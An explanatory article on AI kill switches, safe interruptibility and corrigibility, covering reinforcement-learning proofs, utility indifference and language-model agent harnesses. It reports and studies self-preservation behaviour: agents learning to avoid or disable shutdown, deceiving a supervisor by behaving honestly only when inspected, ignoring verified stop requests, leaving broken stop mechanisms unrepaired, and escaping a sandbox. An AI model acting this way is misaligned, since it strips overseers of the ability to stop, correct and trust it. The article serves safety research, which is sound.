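# AI kill switches and safe interruptibility

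## What a kill switch must do when the system can learn

A kill switch for an AI system is any mechanism that lets an authorised person or device stop the system while it is running. It may be a red button on a robot's casing, a command that ends a computer process, or an automatic rule that triggers a stop when a sensor detects a cliff edge. On a machine whose behaviour never changes, the switch only has to halt the activity. A system that adjusts its behaviour to what happens to it, or that plans ahead, must also not come to prevent, avoid or provoke the stop. Researchers call this property safe interruptibility, meaning that interruptions do not teach the system to prevent or seek them and do not impair its learning of the task.

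An interruption is an outside intervention that overrides what the system would have done. A pause is a temporary interruption, after which the system carries on, and a shutdown is a permanent one. Neither undoes what the system has already done. An operator who stops a program halfway through deleting a folder saves the remaining files but needs a backup to restore the rest. Freezing on the spot is also not always the right response, for example when a robot arm is holding a heavy load. The operator wants a safe state, a condition in which the stopped system and whatever it was acting on do no further harm. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, the 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong that gave the subject its name, allows for this by letting an interruption impose its own behaviour, such as stepping back from a cliff edge.

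### The robot that stayed indoors

Much of the theory concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward and enters a new state. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and battery level, the action a command to its wheels, and the reward a number its designers assign to each delivered parcel. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed, and it learns by changing this policy to get more reward.

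Since the future has no fixed end, designers usually discount later rewards. They multiply each reward by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so the agent maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now. A long shutdown removes many later rewards, and γ determines how much that loss counts in the agent's calculation.

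Orseau and Armstrong use a warehouse robot to show how being stopped can change what a system learns. The robot can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry in a box for a reward of 1, because those boxes matter more. Without interruptions, it should go outside. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person has to shut it down quickly and carry it in, so it earns nothing. If each trip is treated as a single choice and discounting is ignored, going outside now earns an average of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. That is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay in. With these rewards, staying in becomes the better choice once people stop more than 40% of the trips.

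The switch worked every time, and the reward was correct. Orseau and Armstrong assume a correct reward function to isolate this problem. The robot learned a bias because interventions that the operators regarded as external to the task entered its estimate of the task. It needs no concept of being off or wish to survive to learn this bias. If a door jammed on half the trips instead of a person intervening, the calculation would be the same. The bias can also run the other way. If the person who came out in the rain also brought the box in, and the robot got the credit, being stopped would be a good way for it to get reward.

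This matters in practice because developers often interrupt a system during training in ways it will never encounter in use. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016), the Oxford centre where Armstrong worked, gave the example of a Mars rover that learns on Earth, where staff shut it down and return it to its starting point whenever it goes out of bounds. There may be nobody to do this on Mars. The institute's other example was an automated delivery vehicle, which should not learn to behave differently when someone is watching.

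Armstrong warned that the obvious remedy, deleting interrupted episodes from the training data, changes behaviour in unfortunate ways. If staff catch a robot each time it is about to roll into a stairwell and then delete those episodes, only the approaches that ended well remain, and the stairwell looks harmless. More generally, as El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) explain in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an agent learns that it can never arrive in a state if every record of its arriving there is deleted.

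How interruptions affect what a system learns depends heavily on its learning rule. An on-policy learner estimates the value of the behaviour it follows, interruptions included, while an off-policy learner estimates the value of the best behaviour, even if it behaved differently while gathering experience. In the warehouse example, suppose each rain stop is recorded as the robot's own action, "shut down", worth 0, alongside the action "carry box", worth 1. An on-policy learner values being outside at the mixture of the two, 0.5, and stays in, whereas an off-policy learner uses the higher value, 1, and keeps going out.

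That result depends on how the stop is recorded. If it is recorded as an event in the environment, like bad weather, that happens on half of all trips, both learners arrive at 0.5 and stay in. Orseau and Armstrong therefore model an interruption as a temporary takeover of the agent's policy. The agent has a base policy, which it normally follows, and an interruption policy, which the operator imposes for a time, so it appears to the learner that the agent chose to stop. Using this model, they prove that, under stated conditions, some common learning algorithms are safely interruptible and others become so with a small change.

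### From the chess robot to the "big red button"

A system that plans can work out that it should avoid being stopped, even if it has never been stopped before. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made this argument well known. Omohundro (2008) claimed that even a chess-playing robot, built without special precautions, "will resist being turned off". The robot chooses whichever actions lead to the most good chess, and it can't play while it is off, so it favors actions that keep it running over those that leave it open to being turned off. In a talk in Memphis in March of that year, later posted as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro added that the robot would also try to break into other machines and copy itself. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later text on his website, addresses roboticists' common reassurance to nervous onlookers that one can always unplug the robot.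 A robot that plans would treat being unplugged as another obstacle to playing chess. Scientific American ran a version of the argument in which a robot that fetches coffee disables its own off switch because it can't fetch coffee while it is off.

Audiences objected, sometimes angrily, that this was anthropomorphism. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, replied that the logic applies to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including companies and bacteria, and fails only for odd goals such as turning oneself off. This answers the objection, because the argument doesn't assume that the system has fear or any other feeling. But his conclusion is broader than his premises support. They require a system that represents being off as an outcome, can take some action that affects that outcome, and chooses by long-run consequences. A chess program that can only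 output moves cannot stop anyone from unplugging it, however well it plays. Experiments are needed to determine how far a given system meets these conditions.

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. The AI could still defect, but it would first have to seize the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong suggested changing the AI's goals so that it valued being blown up and not being blown up equally. Such an AI might still defect, but it would most likely leave the detonator alone, because extra steps would give its plan more ways to fail.

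The 2016 paper extended this concern to agents that learn. MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley with which Armstrong was also associated, presented it as a new approach to corrigibility, the broader aim of building agents that help their operators correct, improve or replace them. Safe interruptibility is one part of that aim. A safely interruptible agent accepts interventions in its day-to-day behaviour but may not accept a change to its goals. It also has no reason to prepare for an interruption, because it acts as though no more will come, yet an operator would want it to leave its work in good order before a planned nightly shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong say that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

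News coverage left out most of this. The abstract contains the phrase "big red button", which reached the headlines within days. Business Insider's *Google has developed a 'big red button'* (2016) announced a device that could interrupt artificial intelligence and stop it from causing harm. TechRadar's *Don't panic* said Google was working on a switch for turning off superintelligent systems, and ITPro's *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful* described the button as a way to stop robots from ruling humanity. Orseau was calmer in a remark to the BBC, quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *How to stop robots from taking over* (2016). He said there was no cause for worry given what was known at the time, but that work on safety should begin before problems arose.

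A year later, El Mhamdi and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL corrected the newspapers. They called the red-button description misleading, because "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge" and the hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid deactivation. The correction is accurate about the 2016 paper, which contains no switch. EPFL's own press release, *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, was less careful. It described the 2016 method as weighting the robot's reward by the chance of rain, which is closer to Armstrong's earlier proposal of compensatory rewards than to the takeover of the policy that he and Orseau adopted. The release also quotes Rachid Guerraoui, one of the group, as saying that AI "will always seek to avoid human intervention", although his own paper names a standard algorithm that does not do so when trained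 alone with enough exploration.

### Language models and the harness

Language-model agents, the systems that now raise the question most often, are built differently from the warehouse robot. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything except the model. The harness sends the model its instructions and the history so far. If the model's reply includes a request to run a command or open a file, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness's tasks include controlling what input the model receives, which tools it may call and when execution may stop.

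An operator can therefore intervene in the text or in the loop. If the operator inserts a message telling the agent to stop, the outcome depends on what the model writes next. If the harness stops calling the model and running commands, the agent stops regardless of what the model would have written. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) defines a harness as having at least one control that works without relying on the model's compliance.

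Most deployed language models do not learn while they work the way the warehouse robot does, because their parameters stay fixed from one task to the next. A bias like the robot's would have to develop during training. But a model can reason like the chess robot within a single session if it infers from the text it is processing that a stop would leave its task unfinished.

### Three ways a stop can fail

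The simplest failure is that no one can stop the system, because it has no switch, no one is on duty, or the person who sees the harm lacks the authority to order a halt. *The Law of Stop* (2026), an analysis of AI incidents, examined cases in which a stop was possible but absent, and found that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and the technology in 126. Where the harm was physical or the system was autonomous, however, the technology was usually what was missing. So the remark that a kill switch is no technical challenge is true of a robot on a bench, but much less true of the systems people would most want to stop.

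A kill switch can also stop the machine in front of the operator while the agent's work continues elsewhere. The agent may have started a job on a rented server, passed part of the work to another agent, or handed out a password that still opens an account. This can happen without the agent resisting shutdown, if its work has spread beyond what the switch controls, such as to a program on someone else's computers. LawAI (2026), a research institute on law and AI, describes a July 2026 breach in which OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face.

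Systems that learn or plan can fail in a way other systems cannot, called interference, in which the system acts to prevent, delay or cause its own interruption. It can do this without touching the switch. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking, each rewarded for speed and penalised for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the leading car, often takes over and brakes, while Bob, in the car behind, never intervenes. Braking slows both cars, and Adam does not dare to brake when Bob's car is close, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely and accept the small penalty. Adam's brake still works, but he is afraid to use it even when there is snow on the road.

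Interference is harder to establish with language-model agents, because an agent that keeps working after a stop request may have misread the request or thought it was forged. The neutral term for any response other than stopping is therefore non-compliance. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents kept working even after checking that the request was genuine.

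## Proofs that some learners can be interrupted safely

The warehouse robot stayed indoors because being stopped had lowered its estimate of the value of going outside. Orseau and Armstrong wanted operators to be able to stop a robot repeatedly while it learns without causing this bias. To prove anything about this, they first had to define an interruption precisely.

### The interruption scheme

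Designers set up an interruption scheme by choosing three things. The initiation function I takes the history h, meaning everything the agent has done and observed so far, and returns a number from 0 to 1 indicating whether the situation calls for an interruption. It might return 1 when a sensor detects a cliff edge or a digitally signed message arrives from the operator, and 0 otherwise. The interruption policy, πᴵᴺᵀ, is the behaviour that takes over, such as stepping back or stopping the motors. The third choice, θₜ (theta), is a number from 0 to 1 that limits how likely the takeover is at step t.

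At each step, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θₜI(h) and its base policy π the rest of the time. The probability that it takes action a is therefore

INT(π)(a | h) = θₜI(h) · πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) + (1 − θₜI(h)) · π(a | h)

where INT(π) stands for the mixture of the two, called the interruptible policy. Suppose the cliff sensor fires, so that I is 1, and θₜ is 0.9. If the base policy always walks forward and the interruption policy always steps back, the robot steps back nine times in ten and walks forward once in ten.

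θ is the probability that the agent obeys once someone has pressed the button, not the probability that someone presses it, so a share 1 − θ of the presses has no effect. The switch is designed to fail sometimes because of how these agents explore.

The formula changes only how the agent's action is chosen. Each action still leads to the next state and reward under the same rules of the environment. When a takeover makes the robot step back, the learner observes the result of stepping back from that spot, which doesn't depend on who chose the step. If the stop were part of the environment instead, it would count against walking forward, as it counted against going outside in the warehouse example.

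### What the definition demands

Orseau and Armstrong want an agent that, however often people have interrupted it, learns to act as if no one will interrupt it again. They make this precise by comparing two futures that start from the same past. Take the history that the interrupted agent has produced up to step t, and switch the interruptions off from then on. Let Vₜ(π) be the expected discounted reward if the agent's base policy carries on from there, and Vₜ(π*) the expected discounted reward if the best possible policy for the task takes over. The base policy is asymptotically safely interruptible, in the strong sense, if for every initiation function and every interruption policy there is a sequence θₜ rising to 1 such that, with probability one,

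Vₜ(π*) − Vₜ(π) → 0 as t → ∞

In the weak sense, only the average of this gap over all steps so far has to shrink to zero, so the agent may keep lapsing as long as the lapses become rare. Both futures start from the same history because interruptions push an agent into situations it would not have reached alone and may be unable to get back from.

The definition assumes that the agent obeys interruptions. The takeover is part of how the agent runs, and the base policy cannot refuse it when it happens. The proofs therefore only need to address how interruptions affect learning.

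### An agent that avoids the button for good reason

A two-state world with a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to show the conflict. In state 1, action a gives the agent a reward of 1 and moves it to state 2, while action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps it in state 1. In state 2, action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0. The operator interrupts the agent in state 2 by forcing it to take action b.

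Without interruptions, the agent should always take a. It then earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which adds up to 2. Staying in state 1 forever earns 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8.

With interruptions, moving to state 2 still gives an immediate reward of 1. The next step gives a reward of 1 only if no interruption occurs, so its average reward is 1 − θ, which discounting halves. All later steps together add at most 0.5, even if each gives the full reward of 1. When θ is 0.5, the total is at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75, and a higher θ lowers this limit. An agent that accounts for interruptions therefore does better by staying in state 1, where the operator never interrupts it and its total reward is 1.8.

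Orseau and Armstrong call this behaviour int-optimal, since no other policy earns more while the interruptions continue. It doesn't meet even the weak form of their definition of safe interruptibility, because with the interruptions off it earns 1.8 where 2 is available, and that gap never closes. The policy that always takes action a meets the definition, although it earns less than it could under interruption. So an agent that always maximises the reward it actually receives can't be safely interruptible.

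### Q-learning, Sarsa and a one-line repair

If developers could finish training before anyone interrupted the agent, they could find the optimal policy first and add the switch afterwards. The difficulty arises when the agent keeps learning while people are stopping it. Orseau and Armstrong examine two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Each keeps a table Q with one entry for every combination of state and action, which estimates the discounted reward that will follow from taking that action in that state. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Both algorithms then move the entry for (s, a) a fraction α of the way towards a new estimate:

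Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)], with the maximum over all actions a′

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ · Q(s′, a′)], where a′ is the action the agent takes next

In the two-state world, interruptions change Sarsa's estimates but not Q-learning's. The table starts out correct for the task without interruptions. The entry for going to state 2 is 2, and the entry for staying in state 1 is 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. In state 2, action a is worth 2 and action b is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. When the agent goes to state 2 and the operator forces b, Q-learning uses the best entry for state 2 and computes 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so its estimate does not change. Sarsa uses the entry for the forced action and computes 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If the operator interrupts half the visits, Sarsa's new estimates average 1.75. The entry for going to state 2 falls below the one for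 staying, and the agent begins to stay.

The proof for Q-learning uses an older result that Q-learning's table converges to the true optimal values under any policy, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. This includes interruptible policies that meet the condition. If the base policy also relies more and more on the best entries in the table, it becomes optimal in the limit, so Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense. Sarsa's table instead converges to the values of the interruptible policy, and in the two-state world these values keep the agent in state 1. Sarsa is therefore not safely interruptible even in the weak sense.

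The repair changes one term:

Safe Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ · Q(s′, a′)], where a′ is drawn from the base policy at s′

When the operator forces b in state 2, Safe Sarsa computes its estimate with the action that the base policy would have chosen there. That action is a, apart from occasional random exploration, so the estimate is 2 again. Safe Sarsa then makes the same update that ordinary Sarsa would make without interruptions, so it converges to the same optimal values.

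### Why the switch has to fail sometimes

These proofs require the agent to keep exploring. If the operator stops the robot every time it comes near the cliff, and the switch always works, the robot never finds out what else it could do there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore raise θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, slowly to 1. In one of their schedules, the agent explores at random with probability ε = c/√n on its nth visit to a state, and θ is 1 − c′/√n, with c and c′ constants between 0 and 1. The probability that the agent takes a random action without being overridden is then at least ε(1 − θ) = cc′/n. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent tries every action infinitely often. If ε and 1 − θ each shrank like 1/n, their product would shrink like 1/n², which has a finite sum, and uninterrupted exploration could eventually stop.

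With c′ at 1, one press of the switch in ten fails on the hundredth visit to a state, and one in a hundred fails on the ten-thousandth. A smaller c′ makes the switch more dependable from the start but slows exploration. An emergency stop of this kind would be hard to defend on a machine that could hurt someone. The slow schedule guards against the worst case, in which the operator tries to interrupt at every step. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that this should not happen in practice, so θ could rise faster. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether it can do so with a guarantee.

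The proofs also assume a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from every other. This excludes irreversible accidents and permanent shutdown by a kill switch, because the agent couldn't return to earlier states after either. The theorems cover repeated pauses during learning, and they don't guarantee how the agent will behave after any particular number of steps.

The assumption of a correct reward function matters because a safely interruptible agent does not learn from being stopped, so it does not learn that people disliked what it was doing. If the reward wrongly favours walking along the cliff edge, the robot will return there after every interruption, and the operator will have to keep watching it.

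### The result for an ideal agent

Q-learning and Sarsa are simple algorithms, but worries about kill switches mostly concern powerful planners, so Orseau and Armstrong also prove a result about an idealised agent that no computer could run. The best-known such agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which starts with a prior probability for every computable environment, updates these probabilities as it observes, and plans optimally. AIXI doesn't suit their purpose because it explores too little, and so can fall permanently short of the optimum even when nobody interrupts it. They instead use an agent by Tor Lattimore and Hutter, which works through a fixed list of deterministic computable environments, picks the first one that fits everything it has observed, and follows the best plan for it. Now and then it acts at random for a stretch of steps, and these stretches grow longer over time.

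Orseau and Armstrong make the random stretches more frequent. In the original design, a stretch begins at step t with probability 1/t, which would have limited θ to 1 − 1/log(log t). With natural logarithms, about 38% of presses would still have no effect after a million steps. Raising the probability to about 1/(2√t) lets θ follow 1 − 1/log(t + 1), which cuts that share to about 7%.

In the proof, the agent moves down its list of candidate environments whenever an observation contradicts the current one. It never moves past the true environment, which no observation can contradict, so after a finite time it settles on one candidate. That candidate may still be wrong. But if its plan earned noticeably less than the best plan for the true environment, following one of these two plans for a limited number of steps would produce an observation that contradicts the candidate. During a random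 stretch, the agent would eventually follow that plan for long enough without an interruption, and would then drop the candidate. The candidate it settles on must therefore have a plan that is close to optimal, at least on average over time, so the agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense.

Orseau and Armstrong offer this as a counterexample to the argument of Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown. It does show that resistance doesn't follow from intelligence alone. However, the agent in the proof plans as if it will always carry out its own choices, because the interruptions are part of the agent and do not appear in its model of the environment. A practical system that builds its model from experience or text may well include the operator and the button in it. An agent that plans as if it will never be stopped has no reason to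 disable the button, but it also has no reason to protect it, and would cut through the button's wiring if that were the quickest way to its reward.

### Several agents learning together

The 2016 definition compares an agent with the best possible policy. When several agents learn at once, what is best for one depends on what the others do, and they may never settle on anything. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility by looking at single learning steps. It has two conditions. There must be a sequence θ rising to 1 under which the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often. And the way each table changes in a step must not depend on θ, once the state, the actions and the current tables are given:

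P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, s, a, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, s, a)

Exploration is much harder with several agents. In the worst-case calculation, a step counts only if all m agents explore at once and none is interrupted, which has probability εᵐ(1 − θ)ᵐ. If ε and 1 − θ are both 0.1, one step in 100 counts for a single agent, but only one in a million counts for three agents.

Whether the second condition holds depends on what each agent can observe. Q-learning and the Safe Sarsa update both meet the definition if every agent observes everyone's actions and keeps a table for the combinations, because an interruption changes which combination of actions occurs but not its outcome. Tables of this size take a lot of training, so developers often use independent learners, each of which records only its own actions.

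Independent Q-learners cannot be interrupted safely even in a very small game. Two agents, A and B, each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. The operator's interruptions force A to play 0 and B to play 1, and B already prefers 1. When A plays 0, it earns the reward only if B is not interrupted, explores, and picks 0 at random. This has probability (1 − θ)ε/2, where θ is the probability of interruption and ε is the probability of exploring. With ε at 0.2, this is 10% without interruptions and 1% when θ is 0.9. A therefore learns that playing 0 almost never earns the reward, partly because B was interrupted, even though the rules of the game have not changed.

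El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by giving every agent a signal, at the end of each step, that shows whether any agent was interrupted. The agents discard the interrupted steps and learn from the rest. Deleting episodes made the stairwell appear harmless, but here the remaining steps are a fair sample of what each action does, because in this model the decision to interrupt depends on the current state and not on where the action is about to lead. The proof doesn't cover staff who catch a robot because it is about to fall, since they choose which steps to delete by their outcome.

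The same conditions give some protection against a malicious operator. If Adam braked on purpose to teach Bob's car a dangerous habit, the repaired learner would not learn from it. But the repair requires every car to report its interruptions truthfully to the others. The guarantee also covers only single updates. Interruptions can still make agents practise some situations more than others, which can steer them towards one of several possible stable outcomes. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect a related problem when neural networks replace the tables, because a network may fit too closely to the states that interruptions push it into.

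### How other learners respond to being overridden

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether a learner is off-policy or on-policy does not predict whether it can be interrupted safely. The paper extends the usual description of an environment with a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it covers a human who grabs the controls, a damaged motor, and a supervisor who inspects the agent before letting it act.

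Langlois and Everitt then ask what a learner converges to when its chosen action and the executed action can differ. Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best without overrides, and so does Virtual Sarsa, an on-policy method with the same update as Safe Sarsa. Ordinary Sarsa, which they call Empirical Sarsa, accounts for future overrides but not for a possible override of the current action, and in some environments it never converges. Evolution strategies, which randomly vary whole policies and keep those that score well, account for overrides fully because they depend only on the total reward.

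This matters because an agent can get around an override in two ways. It can steer towards situations where overrides are rarer, for instance by hiding from its supervisor or disabling an off switch beforehand. It can also shape its policy so that the supervisor sees no reason to step in. Langlois and Everitt built a small test in which an agent could do either. The agent chooses whether to perform a task in reality or in a simulation, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. In reality, it scores 2 for doing the task honestly and 3 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In the simulation, the same actions score 0 and 1. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3.

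All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended in the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the test.

| Learner | Steers away from overrides | Shapes its policy to avoid them | Behaviour in the test | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | No | No | Chooses reality, tries to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and exploits the flaw there | 0.6 |
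| Evolution strategy | Yes | Yes | Behaves honestly in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality | 2.7 |

An agent that was always honest would average 1.8. The evolution strategy earned more by learning to deceive the supervisor, though nobody had programmed it to. Q-learning scored worst, but Langlois and Everitt argue that it may still be the most desirable learner here, because its failed attempts show the supervisor that the reward has a flaw. They also note that a learner that ignores overrides will not learn to avoid damaging itself if the damage works like an override.

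### Policy gradients and language models

Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, could easily be made safely interruptible. Policy-gradient methods belong to this family, and developers use them to train language models. The simplest of them is REINFORCE. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, the program runs the policy for an episode and then changes the parameters w after each action a in state s according to the discounted reward G that followed:

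w ← w + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) makes that action more probable, so a positive G makes the agent more likely to repeat it. More complex methods such as PPO also subtract a baseline from the reward and limit the size of each change, but *Simple Policy Gradients for Reasoning with Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the term log π(a | s) is central to all of them.

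Langlois and Everitt ran REINFORCE in one small experiment, with three actions that gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and an override that favoured the actions the policy was least likely to choose. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the two better actions, so the override mostly selected the worst one. Its average reward was −0.54, below the −0.46 of Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa and far below the 0.55 of the evolution strategy. They concluded that REINFORCE behaves differently from all the other algorithms they had analysed, and left a precise explanation to future work.

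Whether interruptions affect what a program learns depends largely on how it treats the steps that an operator has overridden. According to Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*, policy-gradient methods typically mask these steps, so they contribute nothing to the update. The formula implies that, unlike Safe Sarsa, masking still lets interruptions affect learning. The actions before an interruption get credit for all the reward that followed, so the reward lost while the agent was stopped lowers their credit. In the two-state world with θ at 0.5, going to state 2 earns at most 1.75 on average and staying earns 1.8, so the update pushes the agent to stay.

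Masking yields the correct gradient for the reward earned under interruption. The model's parameters do not affect what the operator does during a takeover, so those steps would add nothing to that gradient. A masked policy-gradient learner therefore moves towards the int-optimal policy, which fails the 2016 definition. This holds as long as the probability of an interruption depends on the situation and not directly on the model's parameters. For a language model, the situation includes the text it has already written. If a supervisor reads that text and stops the model at suspicious passages, the update will favour text that does not get it stopped, whether the model has behaved better or merely revealed less.

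A fix like Safe Sarsa's may be possible for methods with a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from a state. The program could cut off the recorded rewards at the interruption and add the critic's estimate of what the base policy would have earned from there. The critic would have to learn from uninterrupted behaviour. Training that scores only the finished task, without a critic, has no such estimate to add.

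Recent theory on overrides mostly has a different aim. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, study filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the optimal values are the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or as part of the policy. This does not contradict Orseau and Armstrong, who put the interruption into the policy because it makes a difference. Moving an override into the policy protects the learning only if the value estimates leave the override out, and Markgraf and colleagues evaluate the learner with the filter on in both cases, since the filter is meant to stay. Developers who use these filters often subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, which works against safe interruptibility by teaching the agent to avoid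 being corrected.

Ma and colleagues prove that an off-policy learner still converges to the optimal policy when a language model intervenes in its actions. The theorem assumes that, from every state, the agent does at least as well with the interventions as without them. Helpful interventions, like a tutor's, can meet this condition, but a stop that reduces the agent's reward violates it.

Experiments give some idea of what happens when a learner does lose something when it is interrupted. In a landing task in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), two algorithms learned to avoid interventions, one by landing successfully and the other by staying away from the ground. In another experiment in the paper, ending episodes early was enough to shift a policy towards avoiding interventions, and its success rate collapsed. Avoiding correction is harmless when the only way to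 do it is to perform the task well, but the landing task shows that there may be an easier way.

Something similar could happen to a language model in ordinary training. Suppose a training harness cuts off a coding agent after an hour and scores the unfinished task as zero. With a baseline subtracted from the score, the update makes the steps of that run less likely and favours runs that finished in time or found a way to keep going. Dropping the cut-off runs from the data brings back the stairwell problem, because whether a run gets cut off depends on where it was heading.

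Evidence that reinforcement learning makes language models averse to shutdown is so far indirect. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites 2023 questionnaire results from Perez and colleagues, in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. Questionnaire answers are weak evidence about behaviour, and the results do not show that interruptions during training caused the stronger preference.

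Such training is also limited in what it can teach. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained language-model agents with rewards for outcomes and measured how readily they switched to another action after failures. Training made the agents switch more where switching earned more reward and less where it did not. But when switching was rare in the data the models had started from, the agents did not learn to switch and did so even less often after training. The experiments did not involve interruptions. If the same holds for interruptions, a model will learn to get around a stop only if it has already done so in some training runs and been rewarded for it. Developers who search those runs would have a chance to notice.

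## Proposals that make an agent indifferent to the stop or unsure of its goal

The 2016 theorems don't help with an agent whose model of the world includes the button, because such an agent can calculate what it would lose by being stopped. One proposal compensates the agent for that loss. Another makes the agent uncertain about its goal, so that a person reaching for the button gives it useful information.

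### Compensation for being stopped

Suppose a task is worth 10 points to an agent, shutdown is worth 0, and there is an even chance that someone will press the stop button. The agent expects 5 points if it leaves the button alone. If it gives up 1 point to disable the button, it gets 9, so it does. Raising the value of shutdown to 20 points creates the opposite problem. The agent would then expect 15 points if it left the button alone, but 19 if it gave up 1 point to make sure someone pressed it.

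Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved in *Corrigibility* that both problems are general. If the value of shutdown is low enough, an agent will give up some utility to make a button press less likely whenever it can. If the value is high enough, it will give up some utility to make a press more likely. They considered the second case potentially very dangerous, because an agent that couldn't reach its own button might deliberately do harm to get people to press it.

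Armstrong's idea of utility indifference was to add a correction that makes the two outcomes equally good. The 2015 paper, of which he was a co-author, works this out in a model with three steps. The agent takes a first action a₁, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a final action. One function, U_N, scores how well it does its normal task, and another, U_S, scores how well it shuts down. The agent maximises

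U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does

where f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

and E stands for the average the agent expects after taking a₁. The first term of f pays the agent what it would have expected from the task. The second term cancels whatever it expects from the shutdown itself.

In the example, f is 10 − 0 = 10, so the agent expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. Disabling the button subtracts 1 and now leaves the agent with 9, as does causing the button to be pressed. Because f depends only on the agent's first action, the agent can't change it after a press, so its best option is to shut down properly.

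Soares and colleagues wanted more than this from a solution. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button and have no incentive to prevent or cause a press. It should build other agents only if they also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. These requirements apply the paper's broader definition of corrigibility to a single button. Under that definition, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or creates new systems.

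### What the compensation leaves out

An indifferent agent has no reason to keep its stop button working. If the button is broken and repairing it would lower the agent's expected utility from 10 to 9, the agent leaves it broken.

The same calculation affects anything the agent builds. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a construction site. Suppose that making the machines halt safely when someone presses the button lowers the agent's utility by 1. Without the safe halt, the machines keep running after a press, which U_S scores at −100. The compensation then rises to 10 − (−100) = 110, and the agent still expects 110 − 100 = 10. With the safe halt, it expects 9. It therefore leaves out the halt, however little utility it gains by doing so and however bad the result. The compensation was meant to make the agent indifferent to whether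 it is running, but it also makes the agent indifferent to whether a shutdown works. According to Soares and colleagues, a variant by Armstrong avoids this failure, but an agent using it acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

Their own version has a related flaw. Before it knows whether anyone has pressed the button, the agent acts exactly like one that is certain nobody will. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports Armstrong's result that being indifferent to an event is equivalent, in a certain sense, to ignoring the possibility that it will happen. Ignoring that possibility gives the agent a reason to "manage the news".

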